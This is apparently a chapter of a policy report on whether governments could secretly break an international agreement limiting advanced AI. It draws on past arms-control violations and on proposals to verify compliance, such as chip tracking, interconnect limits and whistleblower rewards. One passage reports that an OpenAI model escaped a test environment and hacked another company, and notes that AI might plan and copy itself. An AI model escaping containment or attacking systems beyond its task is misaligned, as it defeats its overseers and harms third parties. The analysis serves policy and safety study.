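In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most advanced AI. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), this lead would be "enormously advantageous", partly because a government could put a new capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, into military use within weeks. The paper also says that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so it has an interest in describing the lead as valuable.

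The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that many American policymakers and think tanks consider the AI competition zero-sum because they believe whoever first builds something like human-level AI will win. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's official policy supports international work on AI safety but also stresses sovereignty and home-grown technology. He thinks the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security.

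By these accounts, AI meets the condition of high military value at least as strongly as most of the weapons that states cheated to get. But the accounts are predictions, often from people who want money or policy changes. The Soviet biological weapons programme also grew because a few advocates persuaded the leadership that a doubtful technology would become decisive. A government that believes the predictions about AI might cheat even if they turn out to be wrong.

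### Whether fear would remove the motive

Unlike most weapons, advanced AI might frighten the government that has it. This possibility is central to a dispute over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by banning the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued.

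In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that governments frightened enough to accept such a deal would not want to cheat on it. Another replied that each state could still gain an advantage over its rival by having AI somewhat more powerful than the level best for both. This second participant added that if governments thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that.

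An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose one step beyond the limit benefits a state by 3 and harms its rival by 3, while the added danger harms each of them by 2. Together they lose 4, so they have good reason to ban the step. But a state that takes it alone has a net gain of 1, which gives it a reason to cheat. If the added danger instead harms each of them by 5, that state loses 2 and has no reason to cheat.

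Fear therefore removes the motive to cheat only for systems that a government thinks would endanger it more than they would help it. To leave a margin for error, a cautious agreement would also ban less dangerous systems, and governments would still be tempted to build those. A state that built a series of increasingly capable ones could end up close to the danger the agreement was meant to avoid.

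The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. That may be true, and Chayes and Chayes expected compliance for similar reasons, but this is a separate argument from the one about fear. The participant also expected spies to discover a secret project and other states to bomb it, which is an argument about detection and penalties.

Fear could even encourage cheating, because a government that suspects its rival of secretly building a dangerous system does not become safe by holding back. Another participant noted that if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each government might be able to run it without the other knowing. The deal would then survive only if each refused to, knowing it could not check on the other. Refusing under those conditions requires a much stronger belief in the danger than signing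 the deal did.

The AI Futures Project expects poor odds, as well as fear, to deter cheating. It puts the chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at under 10%, and concludes that the attempt would not be worth making, according to a passage quoted on the group's blog. That conclusion also depends on the stakes. With a one in ten chance of success, cheating is a good bet if success would be worth more than nine times what failure would cost. A leader who believed that the winner of the race would dominate the world might value success that highly. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many of its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

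A covert project could also serve as insurance against the agreement failing. Friedman cites the scenario's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A government that expects such a failure has less to gain from future compliance, and a hidden head start would be most useful when the race resumed.

Even people who think superintelligence would kill everyone do not assume that fear will make states comply with a treaty. In the preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties say they are alarmed by the prospect of superintelligence killing everyone. They also say the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify compliance.

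### Lawful AI work as cover

Civilian cover helped the Soviet Union hide biological weapons work among vaccine plants. Whether it would help as much with AI depends on what the agreement limits. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

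The two dimensions cause different problems. If military and civilian uses look alike, states need more monitoring to detect a breach. If the technology is widely used, monitoring exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement, which worsens the transparency-security trade-off.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements possible with intelligence or restricted inspections |
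| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: agreements possible with intrusive inspections | The "dead zone", such as cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 military technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one of these, biotechnology. That agreement, the BWC, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

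A technology can move into the dead zone over time, as space technology did. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from orbital weapons fairly easily. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the United States had no good way to prove it was not one. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

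Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its code, and governments would refuse this because it could reveal how their other weapons and products work. They suggest restricting how states use AI rather than what they possess, though other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

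This is a prediction rather than a result from their data, which leave out both components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. It also applies mainly to limits on military AI. An agreement on large training runs would not need to separate military from civilian purposes, because it could cover every run above a certain size. Similarly, the NPT puts uranium enrichment plants under safeguards even if their owners say they are making reactor fuel.

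Large training runs are also easier to find than most software. They need thousands of advanced chips, in one place or a few linked places, and a lot of power and cooling. The chips come from a narrow supply chain. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt superintelligence development, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

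Limiting compute makes it easier to distinguish uses, but it does much less about integration. Daley points out that the same chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checked how a data centre used its chips could learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. The monitored state also has to consider what a rival's future AI might infer from records handed over today.

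A violator could therefore hide a banned training run in a known data centre, much as Russia used permitted missile tests to develop the 9M729. Inspectors would have to check both where the chips were and how their owner used them.

### Secrecy in governments and laboratories

China has no independent parliament or free press that could expose a covert AI project. Friedman thinks China is poorly suited to independent audits and to truthful disclosure of work with military links. Its companies also publish little about safety. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. But Chinese laboratories have often released their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can learn a lot about what they can build. Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best models private.

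The United States has more people who could object to a violation. Private companies own most of the data centres, Congress controls spending, and the courts can hear challenges. Such constraints on leaders seem to discourage cheating, as Fuhrmann and Berejikian found for the NPT. But the United States classifies a great deal of military research, and its laws restrict what scientists may publish about nuclear weapons. The CIA kept a small stock of toxins after President Nixon ordered an end to biological weapons, so open leaders do not guarantee that every agency complies.

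Private companies add a kind of secrecy that mattered little in most of the historical cases. They routinely hide their research from competitors, in democracies as well as dictatorships. A scientist at a hidden weapons plant could usually tell that the secrecy was unusual, but an AI researcher might see nothing odd about a confidential project. A company might even break the rules without its government knowing. Unlike Biopreparat's staff, though, its employees can usually resign, travel and talk to journalists.

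Plan A would remove much of this secrecy by making companies publish how they train their most advanced systems. Even without such a rule, a rival may be able to detect a project that is hidden from the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which China could tamper with for surveillance. This is a security problem for the United States, but it could also make a covert American project harder to hide.

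### Threats against violators

Some proposals for AI agreements include severe penalties. MIRI proposes penalties that begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could go as far as destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. It imagines leaders telling other countries to prove that they are not doing dangerous work or lose the means to do it, even if those countries consider that a reason for war. Daley suggests milder first steps, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

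Plan A tries to make destroying data centres less likely to start a war. Each side would hold switches that could disable data centres the other built after the deal. Alternatively, the United States and China would build new ones abroad, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. If the deal failed, both sides would be back roughly where they started.

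A violator has historical reasons to doubt such threats. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and Israel bombed one in Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union over its biological weapons or its illegal radar. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. If a violator expects a response to only one breach in 20, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain to deter it, even if detection is certain.

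MIRI answers that leaders who thought superintelligence would kill everyone would accept extreme risks to stop it. This is plausible if they are convinced, since Koch and colleagues found that governments rarely risk war over a breach that does not threaten them, and these leaders would see this breach as a threat. But if all the leaders were equally afraid, few would want to build such a system. The threat of attack matters most when one government is much less worried than the others, and that government may also doubt that its rivals are frightened enough to attack.

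A threat to disable data centres by remote switch would be easier to believe, but it would create other problems. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that radar can warn of a nuclear attack, whereas governments would have to rely on warnings of dangerous AI development from experts who often disagree. A state whose economy depended less on AI might also destroy both sides' data centres simply to gain an advantage. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the switch increases what a state could gain from conflict, which can make a deal unsafe even if nobody cheats. Friedman adds that a government might strike first during a false alarm if it feared losing its own data centres.

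The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone uses the switches. A Plan A co-author replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race and that the group would welcome a better one. The missing procedure matters because small breaches are the most tempting. In the discussion of Plan A, a participant imagined an Indian company that improves its AI but publishes too little about how it did so. Regulators argue for months while other companies copy the method, and no leader thinks the breach is worth a major confrontation. In a case like this, graduated penalties of the kind Daley suggests would be more believable than a threat to destroy data centres.

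### What governments had agreed by October 2026

Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted an international limit on advanced AI that it could secretly break. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a voluntary arrangement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its signatories are American, and it gives the United States no obligations to other countries.

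Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack. As announced, the channel did not limit what either government could build or give either a right to inspect the other.

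An AI agreement with binding limits and inspections would go against the recent trend. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

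Governments might instead agree only on what they can check easily. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues also suggest a treaty among willing states, like the one on cluster munitions, which 111 countries signed but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty like that on advanced AI would leave out the United States and China, the two countries most able to build it.

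### Where the comparison fails

A banned AI system, unlike a hidden missile, may act against its owner. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to 80,000 Hours. A covert project would face the same danger, probably with fewer outside experts to notice mistakes. Secret weapons programmes carry some of this danger too. Anthrax from the Soviet programme killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and the programme continued. But an AI system, unlike anthrax, might plan and copy itself to other computers. Its escape might also reveal the violation, as the Sverdlovsk outbreak nearly did.

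A small lead in AI may also grow, because better AI can help to build its successor. Japan's illegal cruisers were about a tenth too heavy, and that excess did not grow. If cheating let a state improve its AI 10% more each month than its rival did, its AI would be about three times as capable as the rival's after a year, if the two started equal. Iklé already thought that restoring the balance was too weak a response to cheating, and a growing lead would make it much harder. Daley notes that if a lead could become decisive, the state in front would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

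Leads in AI may not grow in this way. Anthropic argues that more compute leads to better methods and so to a lasting lead, but it also says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind, citing estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The critique of Plan A puts the gap at about eight months and leaves open whether it will widen. Anthropic blames the narrowness of the gap on loopholes in export controls and on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. A lead is worth less if rivals can keep copying, but a covert project would be harder to copy because outsiders could not use its models.

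Copying also makes an AI violation hard to undo. The United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other destroy missiles and count the remains. A trained model is a set of files, and a state that deletes one copy cannot easily prove that it has no others. Iraq could not account for all its old shells, and a state that had trained a banned model would find it even harder to account for every copy. Bombing the data centre might not help if the files were already somewhere else. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a banned run before it finished. Daley writes that later detection provides "information, not a warning". Control over chips would still be useful after that point, because the copies would need many chips to do much work.

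A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable systems as methods improved, whereas a 500-kilometre limit on a missile's range meant the same thing in 2019 as it had in 1987. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken eight times as much compute. A developer can also make an existing model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

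MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but it has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to ban. It also cites early evidence that developers tested about two-thirds of recent advances with less computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, so controls on large data centres would miss much of the research. The parties would have to revise the limits repeatedly, and a state with a secret improvement would have reason to oppose any revision that covered it. The parties would also disagree in good faith about what the old wording meant, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the ABM Treaty, and a cheating state could use such disagreements as an excuse.

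## Could a state hide prohibited AI development?

A state could break a limit on AI development by running a banned project on chips that inspectors do not know about, by misusing chips it has declared, or by doing research that needs few chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes an agreement meant to stop all three. Its members would monitor as many existing AI chips as possible, watch the factories that make new ones, and check what declared chips were doing. They would also ban research likely to make AI more capable, though companies could still run existing models for customers. Scher works at MIRI, which wants governments to adopt such an agreement, so his estimates of how well it would work come from an interested party.

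### Hidden chips

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. The buildings are also visible in satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends as an independent check on building permits and company publications.

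A site with 10,000 chips would need about a tenth as much power and would stand out much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, concludes that hiding chips with the combined computing power of even 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that other governments could not rule it out.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips rather than search for secret buildings. They also expect better methods to let scattered data centres train one model together, so a covert project might not need a large site. Progress has been slow. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models by July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A government with thousands of advanced chips at each site could probably do better.

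New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which MIRI thinks only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could install cameras in these plants, count components at each stage of production, and check that workers destroyed the defective ones. The main complication is China's own chip industry, where inspectors would need the same access.

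Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to find, because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the company that owns them, and could probably trace all but roughly a million. Inspectors would still have to visit the owners and count the chips, because ownership doesn't establish where a chip is.

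A member of MIRI's governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but admits that "nobody knows". His guess assumes governments cooperate with fairly invasive inspections. It includes chips that a state hides before the agreement starts and gaming chips that somebody collects and modifies.

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimates, for the deal in its *AI 2040* scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports that the group expects governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. A passage from the group's study of covert projects, found in the discussion below its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the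 United States unambiguous evidence. The group puts an 80% probability on that range and assumes that both governments act competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without adjusting for the chance that someone later discovers the chips. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

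| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | World total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10,000–500,000 | 20.2 million | 0.05–2.5% |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | About 1 million | 20.2 million | About 5% |
| AI 2040 scenario, one branch | 500,000 | 200 million | 0.25% |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 200 million | 0.75% |
| Astral Codex Ten, untraced chips | 3 million | 200 million | 1.5% |

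The first two rows assume an average chip equals one H100, and MIRI did not itself compare its guess with the 20.2 million. The estimates in the last two rows came without a world total, so those rows use the scenario's. The figures also measure different things. The million chips in *How to Catch a GPU* are those outsiders could not trace from available information, and most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses. The AI Futures figures estimate what a determined government could take.

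Smuggling under today's export controls suggests that the lower estimates are optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which is above the top of MIRI's range. But these smugglers faced customs officers and export lawyers, with no inspectors in Chinese data centres, and some of the chips may be in buildings that an inspector could easily find.

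### How fast a covert project could work

The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting the computing power available for AI research to a tenth would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence about six times slower. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule holds for each further tenfold cut, a project with 1/R of the computing power works more slowly by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ R).

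In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that, so it would be about 62 times slower than an unrestricted worldwide effort. With 1.5 million it would be about 26 times slower, and with 3 million about 15 times. If the unrestricted effort needed six months for the acceleration (an invented figure), the three covert projects would need about 31, 13 and eight years.

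These results depend heavily on the rule. If a tenfold cut slows research by only 3.5 times, the project with 1.5 million would need about five years instead of 13. The AI Futures Project gives the rule for a single tenfold cut, and nobody has tested it for cuts of 100 times or more. The group says its uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group concludes that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is plausible for the smaller stocks but doubtful for the larger ones.

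A covert project could also speed up its work by borrowing ideas from lawful research. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the deal requires AI companies to publish their research, and a breakthrough spreads around the world within days that would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The governments respond by letting lawful projects add chips while restricting new methods. This keeps a covert project behind because it can't copy a rival's chips as it could a published method.

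Under a complete halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, even a slow covert project would get ahead, because nobody else would be advancing. Its absolute size would then matter more than its share of the world's chips. If 10,000 H100s ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is about 3,500 times the size at which the draft agreement would require a developer to report a training run. So even the bottom of MIRI's range would be enough for a serious violation, though not necessarily for superintelligence.

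Chips wear out, and MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink because monitored factories would not replace it. But better methods can make up for lost chips. If a covert project lost a tenth of its chips each year while its methods became twice as efficient each year, after five years it could do about 19 times as much as when it started. If a research ban held the improvement to 5% a year, the project could do only about three-quarters as much as when it started. Chip controls therefore delay a covert project, and the length of the delay depends on whether research stops too.

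### Banned work on declared chips

Finding a chip does not show what its owner is doing with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors must confirm both that a data centre has accurately described the work it reports and that this work accounts for all of the chips' time.

The second task is to account for how the chips are used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.8 million chip-hours of lawful work, 400,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a banned training run that needs 2 million chip-hours, but the same gap every month would add up to 2 million in five months, or sooner across several data centres. Small gaps therefore matter more the longer an agreement lasts, much as gaps in Iraq's old weapons records did.

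Inspectors could check reported work by rerunning a sample of it on other chips and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the contents, since the work might include commercial secrets or military software. Measuring electricity use would reveal fewer secrets, but they doubt that it could reliably distinguish banned from lawful work when the owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

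The proposal they find especially promising is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. But it would also make lawful training impractical on those chips, so it suits a ban better than a limit that still permits some training.

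Where an agreement permits training, inspectors could check the methods used. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to report any training run of more than 10²² calculations, along with its code. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would compare the code against a list of approved methods, and any method not on the list would be a sign of banned research. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers also give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each saved version of a model. The commitment would not reveal the model, but inspectors could use it to detect whether the developer later showed them a different version.

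Many of these tools face the transparency-security trade-off. A security feature inside a chip could log the chip's work very precisely, but China would have to trust chips designed in the United States to report on Chinese data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices outside the chip that both sides have vetted. If no tool is ready, governments can still switch the chips off and check that they have no power. MIRI concedes the drawback that nobody can use the chips while they are off.

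### Research that needs few chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of the methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do that many calculations in about four days. Scher knows of no way to find every group of eight such chips in the world.

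There is also evidence that small experiments are not enough. Developers report that many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large models, so the ideas have to be tested at scale to find out which are useful. Scher also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important new methods depends on how much computing power a training run uses. A researcher with eight chips could invent such a method without being able to tell how good it was.

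The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counted methods and Gundlach measured how much some of them help. If most of the progress comes from a few methods that need large tests, controls on chips would slow research a good deal even though half of all new methods could still be developed. Scher notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much a lack of computing power slows their research. This uncertainty matters equally for his estimates and the AI Futures Project's.

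A research ban would work partly by making the research a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would then fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most people obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies best to companies and universities. A government that ran its own covert project would not prosecute the staff, so they would fear foreign inspectors more than their own police.

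Where the law does not deter people, Scher suggests searching for records, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. He proposes international search warrants, perhaps modelled on the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections and approved by a judge the host country has accepted.

Banned research may be harder to define than to find, and MIRI has not yet defined it precisely. Inspectors who find a uranium centrifuge know what it is for, but a method for running existing models more efficiently might also help someone train a better one.

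### The people who could talk

Informants exposed several of the secret weapons programmes that inspectors and satellites had missed, and a covert AI project would also need skilled people who could inform on it. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress. One of its researchers guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, methods would improve at about a third of the present rate. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do relevant work.

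A small office of inspectors could interview 500 people twice a year, which means about four interviews each working day. For 20,000 people, it would mean 160 a day. Inspectors could concentrate on the smaller group at first, but a state determined to cheat could train new researchers whom nobody abroad had heard of.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. He suggests secure, anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI violation might not produce a fine, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves.

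These methods all rely on people doing the research. AI companies are trying to automate it. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important to the process but that this would probably change within several years. A covert project might then need only a few people to set its goals and keep the machines running. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.1% per person per year, cutting a project from 500 staff to 20 would reduce its chance of exposure over five years from about 92% to about 10%. Its leaders could also choose those 20 for their loyalty.

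A smaller staff would also leave fewer people for foreign spies to recruit, at a time when intelligence agencies may need human sources more. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that these sources will become more valuable because AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure.

Automation would also hinder the violator in some ways. AI systems that do research need chips, so a project that replaced its staff with AI would have more hardware to hide, or less computing power left for experiments. Inspectors could also watch AI systems far more closely than they could ethically watch people. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. But it would work only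 if the violator used a system built by someone else and could not retrain it. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would be especially hard to control.

### Which tools exist

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness | Main weakness |
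|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips log their own activity | Some versions common, but not secure against states | Each side must trust the maker |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | To be developed | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work chips do | To be developed | Needs trusted chips to check results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready | Few or loyal staff |
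| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence | States spy on one another | In use | Hard for other states to check |

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for watching organisations that declare themselves, five for checking how those organisations use declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous systems and methods from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28, such as leaders telling officials to obey the agreement, do not verify anything in the usual sense.

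Verification has not necessarily become easier since 2025, despite the longer list. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for months, while Scher asks how to detect research that might need only eight chips. He therefore relies much more on people and paperwork. For example, auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Employees from different divisions could sign statements that no banned research was under way, and software could scan a company's code for banned methods. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) groups the options more simply, as audits by people, software records, hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers.

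Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras now, if the host governments let them in. The same is true of resident auditors, interviews and rewards for informants. Automated code review is closer to ready than most of the technical tools because companies already use similar software to find bugs, but they don't have to use it against a government that is trying to evade it.

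Estimates differ on how long the rest will take to develop. Astral Codex Ten says that the technology for monitoring declared data centres could be ready in one to two years. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one design for a secure processor attached to existing chips would take less than two years to develop and test, but that the vast majority of mechanisms needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The shorter estimates may be right for a first version, but a device that works when nobody is trying to defeat it may fail against a state that owns the building and has months to study it.

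The six layers are also not fully independent. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in eight. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on the project's staff. A small, loyal team would weaken all three together, and the chance of missing the violation could be close to one in two. These layers are also the closest to ready today, but automating the research would weaken them most. An agreement signed soon could rely on them while engineers built the hardware, but one signed after AI systems had taken over most of the research would need the hardware from the first day.

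## Violations by firms and agencies that the leadership did not order

A state can break an agreement because somebody below its leaders acts without their orders. Captain Lohmann, for example, started some of the German navy's secret projects without telling his superiors. Later cases involve a South Korean research institute, a branch of the CIA and a Japanese toolmaker.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

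In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a government body, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched material. Its enrichment averaged about 10% and peaked at 77%, but the quantity was far below the kilograms needed for a bomb.

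Inspectors also learned that in the 1980s South Korean scientists had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal without reporting it. In 1981 they irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul, producing about 0.7 grams of plutonium, which they tried to separate the next year. South Korea then told the IAEA that it had discarded the uranium assembly without irradiating it.

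South Korea said its government had not known about or authorised these experiments. It said that only the institute's president, Chang In Soon, had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists, and that the government found out in June 2004. POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004) quotes a statement in which Chang said, "We have no ambition beyond science."

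The government's earlier conduct makes it harder to believe that it did not know. The IAEA had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul site in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004. It also refused two requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, and said repeatedly that the laser work used no nuclear material. Officials may have been repeating what the institute told them. Stratfor's *South Korea's Nuclear Experiments* (2004), relying on one unnamed source, reports that some IAEA staff thought South Korea had never given up its 1970s weapons programme, while others were unsure.

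In November 2004 the IAEA board called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA 2004). It also noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The board welcomed the country's cooperation and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea's government deceived the IAEA and escaped without "even a slap on the wrist", while Iran faced indefinite investigation for similar failures. The comparison is reasonable for undeclared uranium work, but the IAEA later concluded that Iran had also tested implosion systems, and it reported nothing of that kind in South Korea.

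### The CIA's forgotten poisons

In February 1970 President Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins. The US Army kept a stock of both for the CIA at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, and a senior deputy later recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stock. In May 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in one of its own storerooms.

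William Colby, by then the CIA's director, explained what had happened in testimony printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). A branch chief said he had decided to keep the shellfish toxin because it had been so difficult and expensive to isolate. When his superior told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the order but left out the toxin, which the CIA had already collected. He and the project officer both said they had told nobody, including their immediate superior. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the Fort Detrick work, so few people could have noticed.

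The account depends heavily on the memories of people with reason to protect themselves or their superiors. The committee also had a February 1970 draft memorandum to Helms about a "contingency plan" for the stockpile, so somebody had at least considered telling him about alternatives to destroying it. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reports that Helms called the episode "an aberration", and that the storeroom held other poisons that the CIA considered exempt from Nixon's order because it did not intend them as general weapons of war.

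The BWC took effect only in March 1975, about two months before the discovery, so for most of the five years that the CIA kept the toxins, the branch chief was disobeying the president rather than breaking a treaty in force. But Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, said the CIA had kept them for five years after the United States made an international commitment not to.

### Toshiba Machine's propeller tools

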